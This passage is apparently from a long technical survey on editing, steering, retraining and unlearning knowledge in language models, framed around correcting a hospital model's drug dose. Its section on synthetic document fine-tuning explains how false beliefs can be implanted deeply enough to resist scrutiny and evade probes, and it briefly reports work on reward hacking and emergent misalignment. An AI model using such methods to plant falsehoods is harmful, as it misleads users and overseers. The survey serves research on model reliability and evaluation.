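ROME changes one fact at a time, but a model in regular use might need thousands of corrections. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads each update over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit, a later method, protects unrelated knowledge more strictly. According to *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025), it projects each update into the null space of that knowledge, keeping only the part of the update at right angles to the keys of the facts to be preserved.

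In the example with two keys, the null space of (0.6, 0.8) is the line through (0.8, −0.6). Editing the first fact along this line does not shift the second answer, whereas ROME's weighting left a shift of 0.9 per cent. But AlphaEdit has to estimate the null space from a limited sample of keys. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the protection is therefore only approximate, and that other researchers have measured how the resulting shifts in other answers build up over successive edits.

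Small side effects from many edits can add up to large errors. Suppose that each of 1,000 edits shifts an unrelated answer by about 0.9 per cent of an edit's size. If the shifts go in random directions, they typically add up to about 29 per cent of an edit's size. If they all go in the same direction, they add up to more than nine times an edit's size, and the original answer is almost certainly lost.

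ROME breaks down quickly under repeated edits. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-2 XL had lost both its earlier edits and its answers to unrelated questions after 25 edits. ROME also failed this way on GPT-J, where MEMIT kept perfect scores in the same test. MEMIT did worse with medical facts in *Beyond Memorization* (2025), where Llama models collapsed completely on some general tests within 100 successive MEMIT edits, while models edited with AlphaEdit kept most of their abilities.

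Results for AlphaEdit vary widely. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) largely confirmed the developers' claim, tested with up to 3,000 edits, that the method avoids sudden collapse. When the study went on to 10,000 edits, performance on several tasks declined steadily after about 5,000 to 7,000. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that over 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3, the main directions in the edited weights rotated far from their original positions and the model's general abilities collapsed.

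A much shorter series of edits reduced a Qwen model almost to guessing. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent, to test models after 1,000 edits. The Qwen model scored 27.5 per cent after AlphaEdit but 60.5 per cent after MEMIT. A Mistral model scored 24.3 per cent after MEMIT. The study ran MEMIT with a smaller sample of keys than its developers recommend, which may have weakened its protection, but this would not explain AlphaEdit's failure.

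Throughout these runs, tests scored the edited facts as 100 per cent correct, and the answers on similar subjects looked normal. A hospital that tested only the corrected doses and a few related drugs might approve a model that could no longer answer general medical questions. These failures matter less for correcting a single dose, but they make repeated editing a risky way to keep a model up to date.

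### Correcting missed medical emergencies

ROME and its successors change a model's weights. Another way to use internal information is to steer the model while it runs, in the hope that it will act on something it already represents. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this on clinical triage, the task of deciding which patients need urgent attention. They used 400 messages and case notes. Physicians had classed 144 of these as hazards and the other 256 as benign.

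Qwen 2.5 7B, a general language model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45 per cent. A probe on its activations distinguished hazards from benign cases with an AUC of 98.2 per cent. Basu and colleagues concluded that the model had near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but often failed to act on it.

They tried four interventions. The first used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, which a user can turn up or down. The other three used Qwen:

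- They trained a sparse autoencoder and raised the 20 features most closely associated with hazards.
- They calculated the average difference between Qwen's activations for detected and missed hazards at layer 22, and added a multiple of it. They called this activation patching.
- They added a similar difference, which they called a truthfulness separator vector, at layer 23.

The last two are nearly the same method, applied at neighbouring layers with different ranges of strength. The table gives the best results for each intervention. The Steerling results cover only the cases a physician wrote for the study.

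| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts turned off (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts turned off (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

With Steerling, choosing concepts related to the hazard worked no better than choosing them at random, and both did more harm than good. At strength 1, patching and the separator vector each lost as many detections as they gained. The separator vector did best at strength 10, but still left 76 per cent of the missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues calculated the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so it might do worse on new patients. The counts also exclude benign cases, where stronger steering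 might have caused more false alarms.

The experiment was a poor test of autoencoders. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on only 62,662 activation vectors from the 400 cases, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features. About 1,455 features were active at a time, far too many for each to isolate a clear concept. Oddly, changing the features had no effect at all. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But doubling the features' strength or choosing random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak or may not have worked as intended.

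The gap between what Qwen represented and what it did is also smaller than the 53 percentage points Basu and colleagues report. They subtract the share of hazards Qwen detected, 45 per cent, from the probe's AUROC of 98.2 per cent. But AUROC measures how well the probe ranks all the cases, while the detection rate depends on the model's threshold for calling a case hazardous and excludes benign cases. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96 per cent of cases correctly, and Qwen answered 281 of 400 correctly, or 70 per cent.

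Some of the 79 hazards counted as missed had in fact been detected. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and did not count advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better version of the program, Qwen's measured detection rate rose from 45 to 73 per cent. About 40 of the errors that the interventions were supposed to correct may therefore have been scoring errors. An intervention could also have "corrected" such a case just by changing the wording of the advice.

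The probe may have learned to recognise where a case came from. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign cases, and the rest were messages from real patients. A classifier that labelled every physician-written case a hazard and every patient message benign would be right in 320 of 400 cases (80 per cent), with an AUROC of about 83 per cent. Basu and colleagues do not report how well the probe did within each group, which would have shown how much it relied on this difference.

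The source of the cases cannot explain the whole result, since 98.2 per cent is well above 83. But the probe's AUROC was already 96 per cent at the first layer, before most of the model's processing. Much of the information the probe used was probably in the wording of the cases, and a classifier given only the text might have done nearly as well. If so, the probe's result shows less about what Qwen's own processing added, and there was less unused knowledge that steering could bring into its answers.

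Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. This would not require changing the model, but the alarm would have to work on real messages, and the study included only 12 hazards from such messages. They also suggest that training which changes the weights may succeed where steering failed.

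## Whether retraining can correct a fact without locating it

Fine-tuning did badly in the tests of ROME, but Meng and colleagues trained on only one sentence at a time. Training on thousands of varied documents can work much better, and it doesn't require knowing where the network stores the fact.

### Why one sentence is not enough

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes its model on the sentence "The dose of gentamicin for adult meningitis is 1.7 milligrams per kilogram." The loss on the figure depends only on how probable the model makes 1.7 after the words before it. Gradient descent can lower that loss by the same amount whether it changes the model's answer to every question about the dose or only how the model completes that sentence.

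De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, found that a model fine-tuned to change a fact overfitted to the particular input and did poorly on paraphrases. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023) reports a case where plain fine-tuning on new facts made Llama 2 worse at answering questions, and adding paraphrases of the training text helped.

Variety made an even larger difference in *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which trained models on biographies of invented people and then on questions about some of them. Accuracy on questions about the others was 9.7 per cent when each person had one biography and 96.6 per cent when each had five that differed in wording and sentence order. The varied biographies were part of the original training, so adding variety later may help less.

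According to *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025), a model that learns from a sentence to complete "A is" with "B" does not thereby learn to complete "B is" with "A".

A linear memory, like the one with two weights, shows why variety helps. Give each wording of a question its own key of length one, and let any two keys overlap by q. Start the weights at zero and train until the memory answers 1 to each of n wordings. The weights are then the sum of the n keys multiplied by some number c. The answer to a practised wording is c(1 + (n − 1)q), because its key overlaps fully with itself and by q with each of the others. Training makes this equal to 1. The answer to a new wording is cnq, so

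answer to a new wording = nq / (1 + (n − 1)q)

| Wordings in training | Answer to a new wording, q = 0.5 | Answer to a new wording, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Each example reinforces what the wordings have in common without building up the peculiarities of any one wording. Language models are not linear, so these figures do not apply to them directly. But a question whose answer depends on the dose, such as how many vials a ward should order, probably overlaps less with the training sentence than a paraphrase does, so it may take more varied examples to correct.

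### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, took variety much further. They implanted 24 mostly far-fetched or invented claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true. In the world of the hot ovens, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
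2. A language model lists types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then thinks of particular documents of each type and writes them.
3. A language model criticises and revises the drafts.
4. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of each of the 40,000 documents and mix in 40,000 ordinary web texts.
5. They train the model to predict the text, leaving the tag out of the loss. They use LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

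The description specifies consequences that the claim alone would not. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, a year on Earth might have a different length, and the documents need to be consistent about that.

Leaving the tag out of the loss is called masking. If g is the tag and x₁, x₂, …, x_T are the tokens of a document, training minimises

−[log P(x₁ | g) + log P(x₂ | g, x₁) + … + log P(x_T | g, x₁, …, x_(T−1))]

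The model learns to write about hot ovens when it sees the tag but not to produce the tag itself, which makes it less likely to bring up ovens in other conversations. Without the tag and the web texts, models often mentioned the implanted subject where it did not belong. In one of the paper's examples, a model with an implanted claim about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy.

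To test whether varied documents help, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse when they had to apply the claim to something else.

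It usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, to instill a claim. Consistency and direct statements of the claim mattered more than realism, and adding or removing well-known institutions made no difference. A notice at the top of every document labeling it synthetic and false had little effect, except on the least plausible claims. The hospital should therefore be careful about repeating the figure of 17 in its documents, even to warn against it, although Slocum and colleagues did not test such corrections.

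### Belief depth

By "belief depth", Slocum and colleagues mean how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from a model's original training. They measure it in three ways:

- **Generality** is whether the model uses the claim in related tasks. They asked models to write code for a smart oven, to advise on temperature safety in bakeries, and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.
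- **Robustness** is whether the model keeps to the claim under scrutiny. They told models that their training had included something false, asked them to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against it over four turns.
- **Internal similarity** is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements, as measured by probes.

They also sorted the claims by plausibility. The table shows how well document training worked on each class. The last column covers a strict test of whether a probe could separate implanted falsehoods from true statements.

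| Class of claim | Example | Behaviour | Did the strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held up well | No |
| Event the training data contradicted | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held up well | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up | Yes |
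| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under scrutiny | Yes |

For comparison, the researchers tried persuasive prompts and the editing method AlphaEdit. They had Claude write 20 prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. Prompted models applied the claims in tasks and estimates, but often gave them up under pressure. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one detail of a story without the rest.

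In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution. The researchers implanted the claim that it had passed by 52 to 48 per cent, then told each model that it had been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. In the published examples, the prompted model and the AlphaEdit model correctly answered that the amendment had failed, while the document-trained model still answered that it had passed.

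Document-trained models also kept to the claims in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English. Reasoning for longer made little difference. In tests with Qwen3-32B, the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one answer about cakes, it described 350°F as common advice but still gave 450°F as its answer.

Training implanted claims much less firmly when they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues showed models full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely. Models trained on documents describing an egregiously false world did not reliably choose it.

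The probability a model assigned to the false answer before training explained nearly 60 per cent of the variation in success on most measures. A hospital might therefore be able to predict how hard a correction will be. A model that already assigns 1.7 a probability of 0.40 should be easier to correct than one that assigns it 0.001.

New evidence can override even a deeply implanted claim. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth, document-trained models became much less likely to repeat the falsehood. When the search returned the false account, untrained models became more likely to repeat it, by about as much. A corrected hospital model with web access might likewise go back to answering 17 if it found the faulty page.

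### Whether the comparison is fair

AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for facts with one subject and one object. Slocum and colleagues had to rewrite each story as single sentences in that form. If an edit included only the statement that "the amendment" had passed by 52 to 48 per cent, the model could not connect the amendment with Kansas. Adding the missing context made the edit less precise, because the activations used as the key also carry information about earlier words in the sentence. Making many more edits for each claim did not consistently help.

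The result therefore shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a story, but it is much weaker evidence about correcting one number. Slocum and colleagues also report choosing the layer to edit by causal tracing, which Hase and colleagues had found to be a poor guide to where edits work. A fairer comparison would use both methods to correct the dose of gentamicin, then test the model on paraphrases, calculations and unrelated knowledge.

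Correcting an error may also be easier than implanting a falsehood, because much of what the model has already learned supports the correction. A model that gives a gentamicin dose of 17 may also have learned that too much of the drug damages the kidneys, which fits a dose of 1.7 better. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on true claims as well as false ones, but used the true claims only as a control for their probes.

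However, a correction has to meet a higher standard than an implanted falsehood. These experiments would count a model as a success if it repeated the falsehood in 90 per cent of answers, but a hospital correcting a dose could not accept the wrong one in the other 10 per cent. The experiments also excluded answers that the grading model classified as ambiguous, and an ambiguous answer about a dose could be dangerous.

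Retraining can also teach a model invented supporting details. One description claimed that traders unconsciously prefer prices that match Fibonacci ratios, and that a Dr Elena Marconi had discovered this. The trained model then cited her research in a trading plan and in advice about a university curriculum. Documents written to correct the dose of gentamicin could teach the right figure along with clinical trials that never took place. Someone would have to check the documents or restrict them to verified facts.

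### Side effects

*Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes problems Apollo Research had with the method. The most important was that models could state a fact when asked directly but did not use it in tasks. For example, documents about European regulators' preference for defensive programming might not change how a model rewrites a program. Documents about the rules for rewriting that kind of program were more likely to work. The hospital might similarly need documents that resemble prescriptions and ward notes as well as textbooks.

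Slocum and colleagues had added the tag and the web texts to stop models from mentioning the facts too often. Højmark and Scheurer wanted models to use the facts more, so they dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web texts. A hospital would partly share both aims. It would want a model that applies the right gentamicin dose whenever it matters and does not mention the drug when someone asks about visiting hours.

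Some of Apollo's models also lost the ability to end an answer and continued into random text. This happened in 2 to 10 per cent of outputs from the open model gpt-oss-120b but almost never with Kimi K2.5. Scores on general tests also fell. Another researcher replied that adding the documents earlier, before a final round of training on conversations, had avoided the loss of ability in a different model. The researcher had not yet published this result.

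General tests can miss other damage. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether various things were real or fictional and calculated

separation = average P("real") for 24 real things − average P("real") for 24 fictional things

Models trained on documents about a single false claim lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite. Their scores on exams in general knowledge, science and arithmetic did not noticeably change. All these models had learned falsehoods, so it is unclear whether documents stating a truth would do the same damage.

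Document training can also fail to change behaviour that seems to depend on the implanted claim. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the automatic tests that grade a model) as compatible with good behaviour. Learning to reward hack can make a model misbehave more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers hoped that a model that regarded reward hacking as harmless would not misbehave in other ways, but according to the paper's full title, the documents did not prevent this. Slocum and colleagues had warned that their results covered isolated facts and might not extend to values or large systems of beliefs.

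### The cost of each correction

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens each, for a total of 20 million tokens. Generating the documents for one claim cost about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one, so the documents for 1,000 corrections would cost between $16,000 and $80,000, before any training. Smaller sets can work for plausible claims if the model sees each document several times. But when the researchers used 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 for the same amount of training, a model's rate of belief in one egregious claim about programming fell from 80 to 50 per cent.

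Developers can put several corrections into one training run. For the strict probe test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 40 claims in a single small model. A later correction would still need another run and more testing.

Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this by training one model to accept any claim that appeared in a special part of its prompt. Each training document followed a prompt containing the claim that the document supported. They tested the model on claims it had not seen in training, and counted an answer as a success only if it used the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 claims, and to 86 per cent after 10,000.

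A hospital could update the doses in such a prompt without retraining the model, but anyone else who can change the prompt could insert a wrong dose just as easily. The model also gave up these claims more readily than a model trained on documents about each claim. Sutradhar and Roger present the method as a research tool and do not recommend it for models in public use.

### Checking the result from inside and outside

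None of this training requires reading a model's internals, but the test of internal similarity does. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. After either prompting or document training, the probes usually classed the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false. But prompted models often abandoned the claims under questioning, a weakness that the standard probes did not detect.

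The stricter probes were trained on implanted true and false claims as well as untouched facts. Each was trained on 59 subjects and tested on a sixtieth, so it could not just memorise which claims were false. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but that does not prove the model disbelieved them. The generated documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text. When the researchers examined one of these probes with a sparse autoencoder, it seemed to rely partly on features for what is normal and what is hypothetical.

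Internal evidence becomes more valuable when developers train a model on the same behaviour they use to test it. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded one version of their model for using a claim without mentioning the prompt, which was also how they measured success. They acknowledged that the model might have learned only not to mention the source. They therefore also used the Jacobian lens to count words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's internal readings. The original model's readings contained many such words when the prompt included a falsehood, while the trained model's readings resembled its readings for true facts. This is some evidence that the trained model was not rejecting the claim internally, though the lens could miss a rejection that took another form.

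Retraining can still largely work for a customer who has only a fine-tuning interface. OpenAI's interface for GPT-4.1 did not accept plain documents, so Slocum and colleagues uploaded invented conversations in which the assistant stated the claim. The method worked very well, and best on the largest model in the GPT-4.1 series. In their experiments with Llama, conversations worked as well as documents only when the training loss covered the user's words as well as the assistant's. A customer may not be able to choose what the loss covers, but the GPT-4.1 results suggest that the method can succeed through a commercial interface anyway.

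The hospital could therefore generate conversations about gentamicin, mix in ordinary ones and upload them to retrain the model. It could then test the retrained model with paraphrases, calculations and arguments for the wrong dose, but it could not run a probe or the Jacobian lens. It would also have to repeat the correction and the tests whenever the company replaced the underlying model.

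## Whether knowledge said to be unlearned is gone

If a court orders a developer to remove patients' home addresses from a model, any trace left in the weights matters more than a trace of an old dose would after a correction, because someone who trains the model further may bring the addresses back. Several unlearning methods can stop a model from giving out such information, but it is harder to tell whether the information has left the weights.

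### What counts as gone

By the strict definition, an unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one retrained without the material. *SoK* states this in terms of probability. For every set S of possible weights, and for small numbers ε and ζ,

P(unlearned model's weights are in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model's weights are in S) + ζ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and ζ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

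Suppose S contains all the weights that make a model give the dose as 17, and 20 per cent of models retrained without one faulty web page still give 17 because other pages repeat the figure. With ε at 0.1 and ζ at 0.001, at most 22.2 per cent of unlearned models may give 17.

The condition applies to every set of weights, including the set from which a model would quickly relearn the material. An unlearned model that never mentions an address still fails the standard if it relearns the address much faster than a model that never saw it.

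Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal fact by fact. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949, training would have produced slightly different weights. On their definition, an unlearning procedure U has removed the date only if the weights it produces give no clue to which year is right. If θ is the original weights and Y the right answer, this means that

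I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the information that one quantity gives about the other. The definition is meant for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

A model retrained without the faulty web page can therefore meet the strict definition but not this one, if it learned the figure of 17 from another page.

Retraining from scratch for every request would cost too much, so most research concerns approximate methods. Some come with a proof that bounds how far the resulting model can differ from a retrained one. For example, a developer can get such a bound by fine-tuning the model on the data to be kept while adding random noise to the weights. *SoK* extends these proofs to bound how much knowledge small changes to the weights could bring back. The methods researchers usually test on language models have no such guarantee.

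### How approximate methods change a model

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with one sign reversed:

new weight = old weight + (step size × gradient on the material to forget)

Each step of gradient ascent raises the loss on the unwanted text, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that text. The loss has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it by lowering an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a billion, and these continued changes damage other knowledge. *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) used gradient ascent to make an image generator forget the handwritten digit 1. Its images' measured distance from real ones, where lower is better, rose from 20.7 to 612.3. A face generator given the same treatment produced only white images.

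Gradient difference limits the damage by also training on material to be kept. It minimises

−(loss on the material to forget) + α × (loss on the material to keep)

where α sets the balance between the two.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, borrows from training in which a model learns to prefer one answer to another, and treats the material to be forgotten as a rejected answer. If r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, the loss is

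(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting. At the start r is 1, and NPO pushes the answer's log-probability down exactly as hard as gradient ascent does. With β at 1, once the answer has become a hundred times less likely, NPO pushes only 2 per cent as hard. It therefore does less damage after the answer has almost disappeared.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets a model's activations instead of its answers. It trains the weights so that hazardous text produces disturbed activations in some layers, while harmless text produces nearly the same activations as before. The training program needs access to the activations, but nobody has to interpret them.

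Each of these methods can succeed on its own terms without removing the information.

### Questions, probes and relearning

The simplest check is to ask the model about the material it was meant to unlearn, but the result depends on how often and in what form the tester asks. Deeb and Roger cite a model that had supposedly unlearned the Harry Potter books but still gave some of the information when the format of the questions changed.

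Asking a model the same question many times can also change the result. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that had learned facts about invented authors. After unlearning with NPO, the model scored 18.6 out of 100 for revealing right answers, but 75.9 when the researchers counted only the most revealing of 64 attempts. By that second measure, the original model scored 84.3 and the model unlearned with RMU scored 96.7. The RMU model outscored the original even though unlearning can hardly have added facts, so some of the right answers were probably lucky guesses, and a model that had never learned about these authors might have got some right too.

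A probe reads only the activations that a particular input produces, so it can miss knowledge that is stored in the weights but doesn't affect those activations. Deeb and Roger point out that linear probes have low accuracy on models trained with the unlearning method RMU, although some prompts can still get those models to give the supposedly unlearned information.

In the relearning test, researchers briefly retrain the unlearned model and check whether the knowledge comes back. Early versions measured how much retraining a model needed before it could again answer questions about the removed facts. Deeb and Roger identify two weaknesses. Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether 50 steps of retraining is fast or slow. Retraining on the removed facts also teaches them again, so a right answer may come from the retraining rather than from knowledge that survived unlearning.

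### Retraining on some facts and testing others

To avoid reteaching the facts they test, Deeb and Roger randomly split the removed facts into two sets, T and V, then retrain the model on T and test it only on V. Knowing the facts in T must not help anyone work out those in V. For example, a tester could retrain a model on four fifths of the patients' addresses that had been removed from it. If the model then gave the right addresses for the other patients, those addresses must still have been in its weights.

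Retraining on T can bring back V because unlearning may hide all the facts in the same way. Imagine that a model's score for a right answer is s − g, where s is the support from what it has stored and g is suppression added by unlearning. The model gives the answer if the score is above zero. Before unlearning, s is 4 and g is 0. The table shows what happens to a fact in V when retraining removes all the suppression from the facts in T:

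| What unlearning did | Score after unlearning | Score after retraining on T |
|---|---|---|
| Set one g, shared by all the facts, to 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Set a separate g for each fact to 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Reduced every s to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test gives a positive result only when the suppression is shared across facts. A negative result fits both erasure and suppression that works separately on each fact, so Deeb and Roger state that passing their test does not prove that the information is gone.

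They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly with Llama 3 8B. The facts included the dates of events in the twentieth century, general exam questions and questions about hazardous subjects. For each set, they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. They measured recovery as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V / accuracy of the original model on V

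with both models retrained on T, so that practice at answering multiple-choice questions would help both.

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method, as long as unlearning had not seriously damaged other knowledge. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. In one test of RMU on the historical dates, accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25 per cent, but retraining still brought back most of the dates.

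Guessing inflates these rates. If the original model gets 70 per cent of four-option questions right, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means that the unlearned model gets 61.6 per cent. A model with none of the knowledge would get 25 per cent by chance, which would count as a recovery rate of 36 per cent. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the recovery rate from 88 to 81 per cent. This correction doesn't change the conclusion, but it matters for low rates.

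The results differed for invented facts. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birth years for made-up people, then tried to remove that knowledge. Recovery remained high after RMU but was below 35 per cent after the other two methods. As a control, they retrained a model that had never seen the birth years on those in T. Its best accuracy on the rest was 31.2 per cent, so learning some birth years barely helped it predict the others. If the original model had learned almost all the birth years, a recovery below 35 per cent is about what a model with no knowledge of them would achieve.

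Facts added by fine-tuning may therefore be easier to remove than facts from original training. Many unlearning benchmarks use invented people because researchers can be sure they were not in the model's original training data. These benchmarks may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. However, Deeb and Roger tested only one set of invented facts.

They also checked whether the test could detect more selective hiding. They taught a model birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of them while keeping other people's. The first half had not changed since it learned the facts, so it still had to contain the information. Accuracy on the suppressed birth years fell from 98 to 35 per cent, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83 per cent.

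The test does not suit everything a developer may want to remove. A model's ability to write programs does not divide into independent facts, so training on some programming tasks would teach it to do others.

### Suppression inside the network

The toy model separates stored support from added suppression, and Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the same distinction in language models with 3 billion weights. For each number in a model's activations, they calculated

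contribution = activation × gradient of the right answer's probability

A neuron's contribution is positive if it supports the answer and negative if it works against it. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive contributions should shrink. In most of the models, the negative contributions grew much more than the positive ones shrank. Yang and colleagues call the neurons behind this growth "spurious unlearning neurons". The measure estimates the effect of small changes, so it does not prove that removing those neurons would restore the answer.

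To test this, they retrained unlearned versions of Llama 3.2 in two ways. One used 10 or 30 per cent of the removed facts, which concerned celebrities, and tested the model on the others. The other used 1,000 ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with the facts. This resembles what a customer might do with no wish to recover anything. The table gives the percentage of removed facts that the model got right afterwards:

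| Unlearning method | After 10% of the removed facts | After 30% | After unrelated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68 | 73 | 17 |
| Gradient difference | 48 | 55 | 33 |
| RMU | 53 | 76 | 14 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 32 | 47 | 15 |
| NPO | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| SSIUU | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Yang and colleagues developed SSIUU, a method that penalizes increases in the negative contributions so that unlearning has to reduce the positive ones instead.

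All the models scored zero before retraining, because the test included only questions they had answered wrongly. Yang and colleagues conclude that even unrelated training revives removed knowledge. But each question had three options, so a model that knew nothing and guessed afresh would get a third of them right. None of the Llama figures in the last column is above that level. A second model, Qwen 2.5, clearly recovered when retrained after gradient ascent, scoring 64 per cent, but it stayed below a third after most of the other methods.

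The results for invented authors also suggest that unrelated instructions bring back little of the unlearned knowledge. Scores for overlap with the right answers rose from 14–20 per cent to 20–27 per cent, but randomly chosen wrong answers score about 20 per cent.

Retraining on some of the removed facts gives stronger evidence. Scores of 68 to 76 per cent are hard to explain by guessing. Scores near 50 per cent are weaker evidence, because a model that switched at random from each wrong answer to one of the other two would also get half right. With the invented authors, retraining an RMU model on 10 per cent of the removed questions raised its score from 14 to 88 per cent, close to the original 90. Questions about the same author may share names and phrases, but this is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

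Yang and colleagues also found that unlearning can go too far. In some of the later layers, they compared the internal score for the right answer with that for a random wrong one. In a model that had never learned the fact, the right answer should score higher about half the time. After gradient difference, it did so only about 20 per cent of the time, so an unusually low score was itself a clue to the right answer. After SSIUU, the figure was close to half.

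### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

The strict definition requires a comparison with a retrained model, which is expensive for a large language model but practical for a small image generator. Mandal and Gottwald trained generators without the digit 1 or without male faces, and compared them with generators that had unlearned the same material. They retrained each one on 20 images of the missing kind and calculated

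ratio = change in the share of such images from the unlearned model / the same change for the model that never saw them

A ratio above 1 means the unlearned model recovered faster. For the digit, the ratio was between 0.26 and 0.32 for every method except gradient ascent, for which it was zero. For the male faces, it was between 1.33 and 1.53. The methods would have seemed successful to a tester who looked only at the digit, but not to one who looked only at the faces. Each figure comes from one run with 128 generated images, so the small differences between methods mean little.

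Mandal and Gottwald take the slow recovery of the digit as a sign that the models had truly forgotten it. But under the strict definition, the ratio should be close to 1. A model that relearns the digit at about 30 per cent of the normal rate may also differ from one that never saw it, perhaps because unlearning left something behind that hinders learning the digit. The zero after gradient ascent is even less reassuring, because that generator no longer produced recognisable images.

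Another test used the loss on an image to judge whether the model had trained on it. The results differed little between the original and unlearned models. But the test could hardly identify training images even from the original face generator, so passing it was no evidence of forgetting. In the relearning test, the unlearned face generators learned to generate male faces faster than one that had never seen them.

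The same problem affects attempts to turn relearning speed into a goal. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure

delay = sum over the retraining steps of (current error − lowest achievable error)

If a model's error during retraining goes from 0.9 to 0.4 to 0.1, and the lowest achievable error is zero, the delay is 1.4. If it goes from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.6, the delay is 2.3. Both models began with the same error, so a test before retraining would not reveal this difference. Tran and Woo then designed an unlearning method to make the delay as long as possible. It combines gradient ascent with small steps towards random weights and further training on the material to be kept.

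Slower relearning is safer if the danger is that someone will retrain the model. But to show that the knowledge was removed, relearning should take as long as it would for a model that never saw the data. Some methods slow down fine-tuning without removing anything. Deeb and Roger tested a method meant to make a model hard to fine-tune on harmful material. After retraining on some of the facts, the protected model did as well on the rest as an unprotected one.

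*SoK* recommends judging a model by how it behaves both in its current state and after small changes to its weights. In its test of image classifiers, models unlearned by gradient ascent recovered a removed class quite differently from retrained models. Models fine-tuned only on the data to be kept behaved much more like the retrained ones.

### Information left in hidden states

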